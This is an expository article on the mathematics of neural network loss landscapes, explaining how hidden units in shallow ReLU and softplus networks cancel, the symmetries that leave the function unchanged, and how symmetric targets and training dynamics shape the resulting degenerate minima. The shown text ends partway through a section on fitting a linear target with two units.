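# Degenerate minima and cancelling neurons in neural network loss landscapes

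## What does it mean for hidden units to cancel?

A neural network computes its output by adding up contributions from many small parts called hidden units. Hidden units cancel when several of them are active but their contributions add up to zero or to a constant over some range of inputs. The loss measures how badly a network fits its data, and the loss landscape is the loss as a function of all the network's weights, the quantities that training adjusts. When units cancel, more than one setting of the weights gives the same output and therefore the same loss. The landscape can then have flat valleys, extra minima and regions where training is very slow. Most of the exact results concern networks with a single hidden layer, because the algebra for these networks can be done in full.

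### The network, the loss and the gradients

A two-layer network, meaning a network with one hidden layer, takes an input vector x with d coordinates and returns

f(x) = c + Σ q_i σ(w_i·x + b_i).

Each term of the sum is one unit. The vector w_i holds the unit's input weights, the number b_i is its bias, and the output weight q_i multiplies the result. The number c is the output bias. The activation function σ is the same for every unit and must be nonlinear, since otherwise the whole network would be a linear function plus a constant. Toy examples mostly use the ReLU (rectified linear unit), ReLU(z) = max(0, z). A ReLU unit is active at x when w·x + b is positive. It adds a constant slope q·w to the function where it is active and nothing elsewhere. The function bends where the unit becomes active, at a point if the input is one number and along a line if it is two. Softplus, ln(1 + e^z),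 is a smooth version of the ReLU, useful where a proof needs derivatives.

The task throughout is regression on a known target f₀(x). Often f₀ is itself a fixed network, the target network (many papers call it the teacher), which has the advantage that the researcher knows exactly what a perfect answer looks like. The residual is the difference r(x) = f(x) − f₀(x), and the squared-error loss is

L = ½ E[r(x)²],

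where E is the average over the inputs. The chain rule gives the two derivatives on which nearly everything else depends:

∂L/∂q_i = E[r(x) σ(w_i·x + b_i)]

∂L/∂w_i = q_i E[r(x) σ'(w_i·x + b_i) x]

The derivative for the bias b_i has the same form with the final x replaced by 1, and the derivative for the output bias c is E[r]. The gradient for an output weight is the average product of the residual and that unit's activity. The gradient for the input weights also contains the factors σ' and q_i. For a ReLU, σ' is 1 where the unit is active and 0 where it is off, so only inputs in the active region contribute. A unit with output weight q_i = 0 therefore has zero gradient on its input weights, and a ReLU unit that is off on every training input has zero gradient on all its parameters.

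Gradient descent changes the weights in small steps against the gradient of the loss L. Gradient flow is the idealised version with infinitely small steps, dθ/dt = −∇L, where θ stands for all the weights and biases together. Both stop only at a stationary point, where every derivative is zero. A stationary point is a local minimum if no nearby setting has lower loss, and a global minimum if no setting anywhere does. It is a saddle if the loss falls in some directions and rises in others. Minima and saddles are usually told apart using the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, whose eigenvalues give the curvature along its principal directions. If an eigenvalue is negative, the loss falls as the weights move away from the stationary point along the corresponding direction.

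A degenerate point is a stationary point at which the Hessian has at least one zero eigenvalue. Even a network with one hidden unit can have such points. Suppose the network is q·ReLU(wx) and the target is ReLU(x). For positive w, the loss is proportional to (wq − 1)², so every point on the curve wq = 1 is a global minimum. Doubling w and halving q, for example, leaves the function unchanged. At w = q = 1, the Hessian has a positive eigenvalue across this curve and a zero eigenvalue along it. But a zero eigenvalue doesn't guarantee that the loss is constant in that direction. The function θ⁴, for example, has zero curvature at θ = 0 but rises on both sides.

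In this literature, "plateau" can mean either a connected set of stationary points with equal loss or a stretch of training during which the loss barely falls.

### One function, two arrangements

The smallest example of cancellation, ReLU(x + 1) + ReLU(1 − x), has one input and two units. The first unit is active to the right of −1 and the second to the left of 1, so both are active between −1 and 1. There the first rises as fast as the second falls, so the sum stays at 2. The sum ReLU(x − 1) + ReLU(−x − 1) + 2 also equals 2 on this interval, but its units are active only to the right of 1 and to the left of −1, so the value 2 comes from the output bias.

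| Inputs | ReLU(x + 1) | ReLU(1 − x) | Sum | ReLU(x − 1) | ReLU(−x − 1) | Sum plus 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x < −1 | 0 | 1 − x | 1 − x | 0 | −x − 1 | 1 − x |
| −1 ≤ x ≤ 1 | x + 1 | 1 − x | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| x > 1 | x + 1 | 0 | x + 1 | x − 1 | 0 | x + 1 |

The two sums are equal for every real input. Flipping the sign of each unit's input weight and bias, then adjusting the output bias, turns one arrangement into the other. This operation is called orientation reversal. Because ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z) = z, each flip changes the sum by a linear term, and here those terms add up to a constant, which the output bias absorbs.

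Input-output testing cannot distinguish these two networks, but they can train very differently. Suppose the training inputs lie evenly between −1 and 1 and the target there is the constant 3. Both networks output 2, so the residual is −1 everywhere on the data and the loss is the same. When both units are off, only the output bias has a nonzero derivative. In the cancelling arrangement, both output weights, both biases and the output bias each have derivative −1, while the derivatives for the input weights average out to zero. Under gradient flow, the loss falls at a rate equal to the sum of the squared derivatives, so at that instant it falls five times as fast in the cancelling network. Whether training is slow at a cancelling arrangement therefore depends on the residual, not on the cancellation alone.

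*Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (Theiss, Saxe and colleagues, 2026) gives a slightly larger example, in which three units make a tent: ReLU(x + 1) − 2 ReLU(x) + ReLU(x − 1). The function rises from 0 at x = −1 to 1 at x = 0 and returns to 0 at x = 1. For x > 1, all three units are active, with slopes 1, −2 and 1, and their contributions cancel exactly. Reversing the orientation of all three units gives the same tent, but the cancellation then occurs for x < −1. All three units are needed despite this cancellation, because the tent has three bends and a ReLU unit with one input makes at most one, so no network with fewer ReLU units can produce it.

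### Cancelling in a region, everywhere, or almost

Both examples show weight cancellation, in which several units are active in the same region and their slopes q_i·w_i sum to zero there. Outside that region, some of the units are off, so the remaining slopes no longer sum to zero and the units affect the function the network computes.

Other units cancel on every input. If two units have the same input weights and bias, and output weights 3 and −3, their joint contribution is 3σ(w·x + b) − 3σ(w·x + b), which is zero for any x and any activation function. *Geometry of the Loss Landscape in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (Şimşek, Ged and colleagues, 2021) calls such units zero-type. A group can have any number of them, as long as their output weights sum to zero. Theiss and colleagues also require that no smaller subset of the output weights sums to zero, so four units made up of two cancelling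 pairs count as two groups.

A zero-type group of two units with d inputs has 2(d + 2) parameters. As long as the units share their input weights and bias and have opposite output weights, d + 2 of these parameters can take any value without changing the function.

Zero-type and duplicate groups are easy to confuse because the units in both share input weights and bias, but the output weights in a duplicate group add up to those of one useful unit. *The Role of Symmetry in Optimizing Overparameterized Networks* (2026) treats the two as complementary. Duplication copies an existing unit and divides its output weight among the copies, while a zero-type expansion adds new units, with their own input weights, whose total output is zero.

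Units whose outputs cancel exactly can still change during training. For a zero-type pair, the average E[r σ' x] is the same for both units, but the gradient multiplies it by q for one and by −q for the other, so gradient descent moves their input weights in opposite directions. Their output weights have identical gradients, so they change by the same amount and their sum moves away from zero. Unless the residual makes these averages vanish, as it does when the fit is already perfect, the pair stops cancelling and starts to contribute to the network's output.

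In the remaining form, two units nearly cancel but never do so completely. *Flat Channels to Infinity in Neural Loss Landscapes* (Martinelli, van Meegen and colleagues, 2025) describes valleys, called channels to infinity, along which two units' input weights approach each other while their output weights grow without bound in opposite directions. For example, suppose two units together compute 50σ(1.01x) − 50σ(0.99x), where σ is the softplus function. At x = 1 the first unit contributes about 66.03 and the second about −65.30, which leaves 0.73. If the input weights move ten times closer, to 1.001 and 0.999, and the output weights grow to 500 and −500, the contributions become about 657 and −656.3, but the remainder is still 0.73. The parameters have changed a lot but the output has hardly changed, so the loss has hardly changed either. The remainder is useful because it approximates a derivative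 of the unit's output with respect to its input weight, a shape that a single softplus unit cannot produce.

A dead unit differs from all of these because no other unit has to balance it. Either its output weight is zero or its input weights are all zero. In the first case, nothing the unit does reaches the output. In the second, the unit returns the same number for every input, which the output bias could supply just as well. Şimşek and colleagues count a unit with output weight zero as a zero-type group of size one, which is algebraically consistent but blurs the difference between a unit that contributes nothing and units whose contributions cancel. Being off in some region does not make a unit dead. In the outward-facing arrangement of the table, both units are off between −1 and 1, but both are indispensable outside that interval.

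Deleting units distinguishes the cases. Deleting a dead unit leaves the function unchanged, after at most a correction to the output bias. Deleting one member of a zero-type pair changes the output wherever that unit was active, but deleting both leaves it unchanged. With weight cancellation, deleting even the whole set changes the function, because the function loses its bends. In the softplus example, deleting one unit changes the output at x = 1 by about 65, and deleting both changes it by only 0.73, though that 0.73 may be what made the fit good.

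### Why the matter gets attention

Redundant units can obstruct training or ease it, depending on how their output weights add up. Şimşek and colleagues trained networks with five units to imitate a target network with four, from 50 random starting points. Only a fraction of the runs reached a perfect fit, although every network had one more unit than it needed. They connect such failures with the many saddles that duplicate groups create when a wide network imitates a narrower one that fits less well. Zero-type groups appear in their account as part of the set of perfect solutions, where a spare unit makes it possible to move between perfect solutions without raising the loss.

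Slow training is the other practical concern. The loss keeps falling along a channel to infinity, but so gradually that a researcher who stops the run will probably record an ordinary flat minimum. Martinelli and colleagues found that gradient-based training often reaches these channels from standard random starting points. Anyone who treats flatness as a property of a finished solution may therefore be describing a point where the loss is still falling.

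Theiss and colleagues add a reason unrelated to optimisation. Neuroscientists and machine-learning researchers often compare networks by their hidden activity. They take the inner product of the unit activities for each pair of inputs and treat the resulting table of similarities as evidence of what the network computes. Cancelling units can change that table without changing the function. In the two-unit example, the inputs 0 and 0.5 give activities (1, 1) and (1.5, 0.5) in the cancelling arrangement, so their inner product is 2. In the outward-facing arrangement, all four activities are zero, and so is the inner product. Theiss and colleagues show the same effect in small ReLU networks trained on XOR, the task of reporting whether exactly one of two inputs is on. By adding units with no net effect on the output, they obtained networks that compute exactly the same function but have almost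 uncorrelated similarity tables.

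## Which combinations of active units cancel exactly?

For ReLU networks with one hidden layer, mathematicians have a complete list of the parameter changes that leave the network's output the same at every input. Proofs of three versions appear in *Notes on the Symmetries of 2-Layer ReLU-Networks* (Petzka, Trimmel and Sminchisescu, 2020), Liam Carroll's thesis *Phase Transitions in Neural Networks* (2021), and *A Complete Symmetry Classification of Shallow ReLU Networks* (Ramakrishnan, 2026).

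Every ReLU network allows two kinds of change to its weights that leave its function the same. One is to multiply a unit's input weights and bias by a positive number α and divide its output weight by α, since ReLU(αz) = α ReLU(z). The other is to reorder the units, so a network with m different units has m! equivalent orderings.

A surplus unit allows a continuous range of perfect fits. Suppose the target is ReLU(x) and the network is ReLU(w₁x) + ReLU(w₂x), with both output weights fixed at 1. The fit is perfect whenever w₁ and w₂ are non-negative and add up to 1. At the ends of this segment, (1, 0) and (0, 1), one unit is dead. Everywhere in between, both units contribute to the slope. So the network can move from two active units to one active unit and one dead unit without the loss rising.

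The remaining change is orientation reversal, which needs no surplus unit but does need the right slopes.

### Reversing a set of units

The identity ReLU(z) = z + ReLU(−z) holds for every number z. If z is positive, the last term is zero, and if z is negative, the two terms on the right cancel. Substituting z = w_i·x + b_i, multiplying by q_i and adding up over a set F of units gives

Σ q_i ReLU(w_i·x + b_i) = Σ q_i ReLU(−w_i·x − b_i) + (Σ q_i w_i)·x + Σ q_i b_i.

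The left side is the set's contribution before the reversal, and the first sum on the right is its contribution afterwards, with the output weights unchanged. The two differ by a linear term in x and a constant. Changing the output bias can compensate for the constant but not for the linear term. So if the other units stay fixed, the reversal can preserve the function if and only if Σ q_i w_i = 0 over F, in which case the output bias must change from c to c + Σ q_i b_i.

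In the earlier example, ReLU(x − 1) + ReLU(−x − 1) + 2, the slopes are 1 and −1 and the biases add up to −2. Reversing both units therefore preserves the function if the output bias changes from 2 to 0.

Ramakrishnan gives an example with two inputs and three units:

ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 2) + ReLU(−x₁ − 1) + ReLU(−x₂ − 1) − 6.

The slopes (1, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1) add up to zero and the biases add up to −4, so the reversed network has output bias −10. Inside the triangle with corners (−1, −1), (3, −1) and (−1, 3), all three original units are off and the output is −6. After the reversal, all three are on there. Their contributions vary from point to point but always total 4, so with the new bias the output is still −6.

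Ramakrishnan offers this three-unit network as a counterexample to a lemma in *Hidden symmetries of ReLU networks* (Grigsby, Lindsey and Rolnick, 2023). According to the lemma, if the lines where units switch on meet one another in certain ways, the network's only symmetries are rescaling and reordering. The three-unit network meets these conditions but also has a reversal, because reversal depends on whether the slopes balance, which the position of the lines does not determine.

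A spare unit weakens the zero-sum condition because it lets the network reverse part of a unit. For example, the two units in the target ReLU(x − 1) + 2 ReLU(−x − 1) have slopes 1 and −2. No subset of these slopes sums to zero, so a network with two units cannot reverse either one. A network with three units can split the second unit into equal halves, then reverse the first unit together with one half, since their slopes are 1 and −1. The result is ReLU(1 − x) + ReLU(−x − 1) + ReLU(x + 1) − 2, which equals the target at every input.

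### What changes with the activation function

Several smooth activation functions satisfy the same identity, σ(z) − σ(−z) = z. For softplus, the difference is ln(1 + e^z) − ln(1 + e^(−z)) = ln(e^z) = z. GELU multiplies z by the cumulative probability of a normal distribution, and SiLU multiplies z by the sigmoid 1/(1 + e^(−z)). In both cases the multipliers at z and −z add up to 1, so the identity holds. The derivation above therefore holds for all three functions without changes. For leaky ReLU, which has a small slope μ on negative inputs, the difference is (1 + μ)z, and Petzka and colleagues point out that their results also apply.

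Martinelli, Şimşek and colleagues (2024), in *Expand-and-Cluster*, attribute this to each function being the sum of a linear function and an even function, which has the same value at z and −z. Reversing a unit changes the sign of the linear part but not the even part, so only the linear parts have to balance.

Smoothing does affect weight cancellation, though. The equation

softplus(x + 1) + softplus(1 − x) = softplus(x − 1) + softplus(−x − 1) + 2

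is exact for every x. With ReLU in place of softplus, both sides are flat at 2 between −1 and 1. With softplus they rise from about 2.63 in the middle to about 2.82 at the ends. So the reversal is still an exact symmetry, but away from x = 0 the slopes of the two units cancel only approximately.

Because tanh(−z) = −tanh(z), negating a tanh unit's input weights, bias and output weight leaves its contribution unchanged. This can be done to each unit independently. Two tanh units therefore cancel for every input if they have the same input weights and bias but opposite output weights, or opposite input weights and biases but equal output weights. The sigmoid satisfies σ(z) + σ(−z) = 1, so the same sign change preserves the network's output if the output bias increases by the unit's old output weight. Two sigmoid units with opposite input weights and biases and the same output weight q add up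 to the constant q.

Other activation functions have none of these symmetries. Martinelli and colleagues list SELU, Mish and the sum of a softplus and a sigmoid.

### Surplus units in a perfect fit

Şimşek and colleagues proved that, for some activation functions, when a wide network reproduces a smaller target network exactly, its surplus units can form only duplicate groups and zero-type groups. The theorem covers networks without biases and inputs spread over the whole space, and it assumes that the smallest network that reproduces the target exactly is unique up to reordering its units. The activation function must be infinitely differentiable and non-zero at zero, and infinitely many of its even-order derivatives and infinitely many of its odd-order derivatives must be non-zero there. Softplus doesn't meet these conditions because it is z/2 plus an even function, so its odd derivatives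 at zero vanish from the third onwards. The sigmoid fails because its even derivatives vanish at zero, and ReLU fails because it isn't differentiable there.

*Expand-and-Cluster* extends the catalogue to networks with biases and to the symmetric activation functions:

| Group | Input weights and biases | Output weights add up to | Joint contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate | Those of one target unit | That unit's output weight | The target unit |
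| Zero-type | Any, the same for all | 0 | 0 |
| Constant-type | Input weights zero, any bias | Anything | A constant |
| Linear | Any, with some units facing the opposite way | 0 | A linear function plus a constant |
| Linear duplicate | Those of one target unit, with some units facing the opposite way | That unit's output weight | The target unit, plus a linear function and a constant |

The linear and linear duplicate groups need an activation function of the ReLU or softplus kind. A pair such as 3 ReLU(z) − 3 ReLU(−z) equals 3z, so one pair alone does not cancel. But several pairs together can, as in this network from Petzka and colleagues:

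ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) + ReLU(y) − ReLU(−y) − ReLU(x + y) + ReLU(−x − y) = 0.

The three pairs contribute x, y and −(x + y), so the outputs of the six units sum to zero at every point of the plane. For instance, at x = 1 and y = 2, the active units contribute 1, 2 and −3. No two of the six units are active on the same half of the plane, so the network contains no zero-type pair.

Linear pairs also make reversal easier, because a network with two spare units can reverse any set of units and use the spare pair to supply the missing linear term. Petzka and colleagues account for this in their classification by permitting the reversal of every subset and tracking one leftover linear function.

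The number of free dimensions a surplus unit adds depends on its kind. In a zero-type group, k units share d input weights and one bias, and their k output weights must satisfy one equation, which leaves d + 1 + (k − 1) = d + k free dimensions. Şimşek and colleagues get d + k − 1 because their networks have no biases. With ReLU, the units' input weights and biases need to match only up to positive rescaling, which adds another k − 1 dimensions. An extra copy in a duplicate group adds only one dimension, or two with ReLU, because the target fixes the direction of its input weights.

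Setting each surplus unit's output weight to zero leaves more free dimensions than having the units cancel each other. With d inputs, k units with zero output weight can each have any input weights and bias, which gives k(d + 1) free dimensions. For two inputs and two surplus units, that is six dimensions, compared with four for a zero-type pair, or five if the pair uses ReLU.

Martinelli and colleagues used the catalogue to reconstruct target networks. They trained several wide networks to reproduce each target's outputs, kept the units whose input weights recurred across networks, and discarded the rest. With networks four times as wide as the target, they recovered 118 of 150 synthetic targets, 111 of them with the right number of units. These targets used an activation function without symmetries. With softplus or ReLU, the procedure cannot determine the sign of a unit's input weights,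 so it picks one arbitrarily and fits a linear function at the end to correct for wrong choices.

### Why the list is complete

The proof for ReLU networks uses the places where the function bends. With two inputs, a unit that is not dead bends the function along its fold line, w·x + b = 0. When the input crosses this line at a right angle, the slope along its path changes by q‖w‖, where ‖w‖ is the length of the input weight vector. This change, the strength of the fold, is the same whichever side of the line the unit is active on, and rescaling the unit doesn't alter it.

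Carroll starts from a target network that has no redundant units and in which every unit has its own fold line. Any network that computes the same function must have a unit on each of those lines, so a network with the same number of units has exactly one on each. This matches each unit in one network to a unit in the other. Two units have the same fold line only if the input weights and bias of one are a non-zero multiple of the other's. Rescaling removes any difference in the size of that multiple, and the strength of the fold then determines the output weight. Only the sign of the multiple, which is the unit's orientation, can still differ. By the derivation above, reversing a set of units changes the function by (Σ q_i w_i)·x plus a constant, so the sum must be zero.

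In Carroll's outline for wider networks, every surplus unit is either dead or shares one of the target's fold lines, and the strengths on each line add up to the target's. This is correct for one surplus unit. With two or more, it misses some cases, because units on a new line leave no visible fold if their strengths add up to zero, as they do in zero-type pairs and linear pairs.

Ramakrishnan covers these cases. The key step is to merge all units that face the same way on the same line, remove the dead ones, and ask when the rest can sum to a function with no bends. Only a unit on the same line facing the opposite way can straighten a remaining fold, so the remaining units must form pairs q ReLU(z) − q ReLU(−z). A set of ReLU units cancels over the whole plane, up to a constant, exactly when the strengths on every fold line add up to zero and the linear terms left by these pairs do too.

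### Flat directions and separate minima

Zero-type groups and orientation reversal affect the landscape differently. A zero-type group creates flat directions. At a perfect fit, its shared input weights can take any value while the loss stays at zero.

Orientation reversal creates a separate minimum. In a network without surplus units, no unit can move gradually from w to −w while the fit stays perfect, because its input weights would have to either shrink to zero, which removes the fold, or turn, which moves it. Every path between the two arrangements therefore crosses parameters with positive loss. Near each arrangement, only rescaling the units avoids raising the loss. Carroll suspects, but has not proved, that reversal by itself adds no degeneracy beyond what rescaling causes.

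Enough spare units can join the two minima. Because the outward-facing and cancelling arrangements from the earlier example compute the same function, so does any mixture

(1 − t)[ReLU(x − 1) + ReLU(−x − 1) + 2] + t[ReLU(x + 1) + ReLU(1 − x)].

A network with four units can move from t = 0 to t = 1 while keeping the loss at zero by changing only its output weights and output bias. Three units are too few here, because the network could then reverse only one of the two units gradually, and the slopes would stop balancing on the way.

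### When the inputs cover only part of the plane

The completeness proof assumes that inputs can lie anywhere, and Carroll warns that a bounded input domain allows further symmetries. For example, suppose the inputs lie between −1 and 1 and the target is zero. The unit q ReLU(x − 2) outputs zero for all of these inputs, so small changes to any of its parameters leave the fit perfect.

Units that are on for every input matter more for reversal. For x ≥ 0,

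ReLU(x − 1) + ReLU(x + 1) = ReLU(1 − x) + 2 ReLU(x + 1) − 2.

Only the first unit has reversed. The second unit is always on, and doubling its output weight makes up for the missing slope, so the slopes did not have to sum to zero. The same method works after any small change to the weights, which means these reversible networks are not rare exceptions.

Gegenfurtner, Grillo and Montúfar (2026), in *The Symmetries of Three-Layer ReLU Networks*, analyse this situation for inputs with no negative coordinates. Such inputs are standard inside deeper networks because each layer receives the outputs of ReLU units. A unit whose input weights and bias are all non-negative is then always on, and adjusting such units can compensate for reversing others, as long as the adjusted units stay on. It is less clear how often this happens in practice. Petzka and colleagues trained a simple network on handwritten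 digits and found that about half of each unit's input weights were negative. This makes units with only non-negative weights and bias very unlikely, although a unit can also be always on for other reasons.

### Are the exceptions too rare to matter?

Phuong and Lampert (2020), in *Functional vs. Parametric Equivalence of ReLU Networks*, summarise their result as showing that permutation and scaling are the only function-preserving changes for networks whose layers do not get wider. They compare only what they call general networks, a class that includes almost all ReLU networks. For one hidden layer and one output, one condition for being general is that Σ q_i w_i is not zero for any non-empty set of units. This condition excludes orientation reversal on the full plane by assumption.

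Their theorem is also narrower than their summary of it. It guarantees that each such architecture has at least one network for which every general network computing the same function can be obtained by rescaling and reordering. Rolnick and Kording (2019), in *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks*, interpret the theorem the same way and show that a set of ReLU networks with positive volume has additional symmetries.

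For two-layer networks on the full plane, however, the objection is correct. Petzka and colleagues proved that rescaling and reordering units are the only weight changes that preserve the network's function if no units can be removed or merged, no two units share a fold line, and no set of units has slopes that sum to zero. Randomly chosen weights meet these conditions with probability one. Ramakrishnan likewise proved that networks with no other symmetries lie arbitrarily close to every network.

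Carroll replies that the exceptional parameters still affect the loss around them, because nearby parameters compute almost the same function. In orientation reversal, if the slopes in F sum to a small vector ε instead of zero, reversing the set changes the function by ε·x plus a constant. If the network fit perfectly before the reversal, its loss afterwards is at most ½E[(ε·x)²] once the output bias has adjusted. For example, if the target is ReLU(x − 1) + 1.1 ReLU(−x − 1) and the inputs are spread evenly between −2 and 2, reversing both units gives a loss of about 0.007, which further training can only lower. The best constant output has a loss of 0.058. A set whose slopes nearly cancel therefore still has a second region of low loss, even though the exact symmetry is gone.

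Zero volume is a weak reason to ignore a set of parameters, because the perfect fits usually have zero volume too. In the one-unit example, successful training ends on the curve wq = 1, which has no area. Zero volume is a stronger reason to ignore a set of targets. A target network with random weights almost never contains a set of units whose slopes sum to zero, so without spare units, an exact reversed solution on the full plane exists only for special targets.

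## How does a symmetric target make cancellation possible?

Orientation reversal requires some of the target's slopes q_i·w_i to sum to zero, and symmetry can guarantee that they do.

If a rotation of the plane by less than a full turn carries every slope in a set onto another slope in the same set, the slopes sum to zero. The rotation only reorders the slopes, so it doesn't change their sum, and the zero vector is the only vector that such a rotation leaves unchanged. Reflection symmetry alone doesn't guarantee a zero sum, because a reflection also leaves every vector on its mirror line unchanged.

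Slopes can also sum to zero without rotational symmetry, as (1, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1) do in Ramakrishnan's three-unit example.

### Targets shaped like polygons

Carroll's thesis defines a family of m-symmetric targets, whose m weight vectors are successive rotations of one vector by 2π/m. If all the output weights are 1 and all the units have the same negative bias, the fold lines run along the sides of a regular polygon with m sides, and every unit is off inside it. With biases of −1, the square target is

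ReLU(x₁ − 1) + ReLU(x₂ − 1) + ReLU(−x₁ − 1) + ReLU(−x₂ − 1).

The slopes form two opposite pairs, and a network can reverse either pair without the other. Each reversal lowers the output bias by 2.

| Units reversed | Output bias | Units active inside the square |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| Left and right | −2 | 2 |
| Top and bottom | −2 | 2 |
| All four | −4 | 4 |

All four networks compute the same function, which is zero inside the square. The last three show weight cancellation, because the slopes of the units active inside the square sum to zero.

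In general, a network with m units has one arrangement of orientations for each subset of the target's slopes that sums to zero, counting the empty subset. The triangle has two such subsets, the empty one and the full set of three vectors. The square has four, because each of its two pairs of opposite vectors also sums to zero.

Ten subsets of the hexagon's six vectors sum to zero. If the vectors are labelled w₀ to w₅ in order, then w₃ = −w₀, w₄ = −w₁ and w₅ = −w₂. For each opposite pair, let d_k be 1 if the subset contains only w_k, −1 if it contains only the opposite vector, and 0 if it contains both or neither. The subset then sums to d₀w₀ + d₁w₁ + d₂w₂. Since w₁ = w₀ + w₂, this equals (d₀ + d₁)w₀ + (d₁ + d₂)w₂, which is zero only if d₀ = −d₁ = d₂. If all three are 0, the subset contains both vectors or neither from each pair, which gives 2³ = 8 subsets. The values (1, −1, 1) and (−1,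 1, −1) give the two triangles {w₀, w₂, w₄} and {w₁, w₃, w₅}. By size, the ten subsets are the empty subset, three opposite pairs, two triangles, three sets of four and the full set.

The count does not rise steadily with m. It is 16 for the octagon but only 2 for the pentagon and the heptagon, because when m is prime only the empty set and the full set sum to zero. Reordering the units multiplies these counts. A network with six units has 10 × 6! = 7,200 separate families of perfect fits to the hexagon, compared with 720 for a six-unit target whose slopes have no nonempty zero-sum subset.

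When m is odd, the reversed vectors point between the original ones, so a plot of the input weights shows whether any units are reversed. When m is even, every reversed vector coincides with one of the originals. All four arrangements of the square therefore have the same collection of input weights and differ only in their biases, as do eight of the ten arrangements of the hexagon. The other two hexagon arrangements come from reversing a triangle. In each of them, three directions have two units with opposite biases, and the other three directions have none. If the biases were zero, reversing an opposite pair would only swap the two units.

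### Does training keep the symmetry?

These counts cover the perfect fits that exist, whether or not training finds them. Hajjar and Chizat (2023), in *On the symmetries in the dynamics of wide two-layer neural networks*, proved that training preserves symmetries in an idealised case. They considered gradient flow on the average loss over all inputs, for an infinitely wide ReLU network without biases. Such a network is a distribution of units over all possible pairs (q, w) instead of a finite list of pairs. The inputs are distributed uniformly on a sphere, and the input weights are initially equally likely to point in any direction.

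Let T be a rotation or reflection that leaves the target unchanged, so that f₀(Tx) = f₀(x). Hajjar and Chizat showed that, throughout training, applying T to all the input weights leaves the distribution of units unchanged, and the network's output has the same symmetry as the target.

For a unit (q, w) with a copy (q, Tw), the gradient for the copy's input weights is q E[r(x) σ'(Tw·x) x]. Because the inputs are as likely to be near Tx as near x, replacing x by Tx does not change this average. The residual is the same at both points and Tw·Tx = w·x, so the copy's gradient is T times the original's. The two units therefore remain copies of each other during training.

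The result extends to networks with biases and to other activation functions, as long as the input distribution has the target's symmetry. For example, inputs spread evenly over a square have the quarter-turn symmetry of a square target, but not the one-third-turn symmetry of a triangular one.

If the shared symmetry is a rotation by 2π/m, every unit in the infinite network has rotated copies with the same output weight, and the slopes of the unit and its copies sum to zero. The zero-sum condition therefore holds for both the trained network and the target. The symmetry also excludes some of the arrangements in the table. A quarter turn exchanges the two arrangements in which only one pair has reversed, so an infinitely wide network with a symmetric start cannot end in either of them alone. It could still end with no units reversed, all of them reversed, or a mixture.

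At finite width, the argument is exact only if the starting weights already have the symmetry. Arjevani and Field (2019) state in *On the Principle of Least Symmetry Breaking in Shallow ReLU Models* that if a permutation of the weights leaves both the loss and the starting weights unchanged, gradient flow preserves that symmetry in the weights. A few randomly chosen units will not have such a symmetry, so Hajjar and Chizat's result is only a rough guide for small networks.

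Hajjar and Chizat also simulated a case where cancellation was possible but unnecessary. The inputs had 30 coordinates, and the target was the length of the input's projection onto a five-dimensional subspace. Many different distributions of units fit this target perfectly, because units with positive and negative output weights can partly cancel. With 1,024 units, the positive units turned towards the subspace and the negative ones away from it. Hajjar and Chizat suggest that gradient flow tends towards a simple solution in which the negative units vanish. Their evidence is mixed, because late in the run the total weight of the units drifted slowly away from the values this solution requires. They could not tell whether the finite width and step size caused the drift.

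### Odd targets and linear functions

A target is odd if f₀(−x) = −f₀(x). For odd targets, Hajjar and Chizat proved a version of the theorem in which the partner of a unit (q, w) is (−q, −w), provided that positive and negative output weights are equally likely at the start. The two units together compute

q ReLU(w·x) − q ReLU(−w·x) = q(w·x),

by the identity behind orientation reversal. Each unit has a kink where w·x = 0, but the kinks cancel and a linear function remains. This is different from weight cancellation, because the two units are never active on the same input and their slopes are equal rather than opposite. An even target, with f₀(−x) = f₀(x), has the reverse effect.

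| Target | Partner of (q, w) | Slopes of the two units | Kinks | The pair computes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even | (q, −w) | Opposite, sum to zero | Add up | q times the absolute value of w·x |
| Odd | (−q, −w) | Equal, add up | Cancel | q(w·x) |

Since every unit has such a partner, the infinite network computes a linear function throughout training on an odd target, even if the target is not linear. When x and −x are equally likely, no bias-free two-layer network can do better than the best linear function. Any function is the sum of an odd part and an even part, and on an odd target the even part only adds to the squared error. For example, if the input is a single number from a standard normal distribution and the target is x³, the best bias-free two-layer network computes 3x. Its loss is 3, compared with 7.5 for a network that always outputs zero.

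Hajjar and Chizat also proved that the loss converges exponentially fast to that of the best linear function if the inputs vary in every direction. But training follows a different path than in ordinary linear regression. The network's slope is an average of products q·w, so its rate of change depends on the current size of the weights as well as the error.

The limit on what these networks can compute holds at any width. Each bias-free ReLU unit is a linear function plus an even one, so the odd part of any sum of such units is linear. *When Are Bias-Free ReLU Networks Effectively Linear Networks?* (Zhang, Saxe and Latham, 2024) shows that the only odd functions that two-layer bias-free ReLU networks can express are linear. It also proves that if the data are symmetric in certain ways, such a network learns exactly as a linear network would, meaning one whose units have no nonlinearity. An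 earlier version, *When Are Bias-Free ReLU Networks Like Linear Networks?*, uses this equivalence to derive exact formulas for how some of these networks change over time.

A related result covers classification. According to *Gradient Descent on Two-layer Nets* (2021), training a two-layer leaky ReLU network on linearly separable classes leads to a linear classifier if every input x has a counterpart −x with the opposite label. Anyone who knows the true rule is linear can create this symmetry by adding the missing counterparts to the data. A network with many active units may therefore end up as a linear function because of how its training set was built.

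Biases remove the restriction to linear functions. For instance, ReLU(x − 1) − ReLU(−x − 1) is odd, but it is flat between −1 and 1 and rises on both sides. Its two kinks lie at different points, so they cannot cancel. Zhang and colleagues therefore suggest using biases or asymmetric data to study nonlinear behaviour. However, training may not make much use of the ability to represent nonlinear functions. In the experiments of *Bias-driven Alignment of Linear and ReLU Networks*, ReLU networks with biases still learned much like linear models.

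### Fitting a line with two units

With only two units, a random start rarely provides the right pair, so training has to create it. *When Both Layers Learn* (Tinaz, Xie and Soltanolkotabi, 2026) analyses this case for the linear target a·x and standard normal inputs. The network is v₁ReLU(w₁·x) − v₂ReLU(w₂·x), with v₁ and v₂ positive. It fits the target perfectly when v₁w₁ = a and v₂w₂ = −a, which makes the weight vectors point in opposite directions and the kinks cancel.

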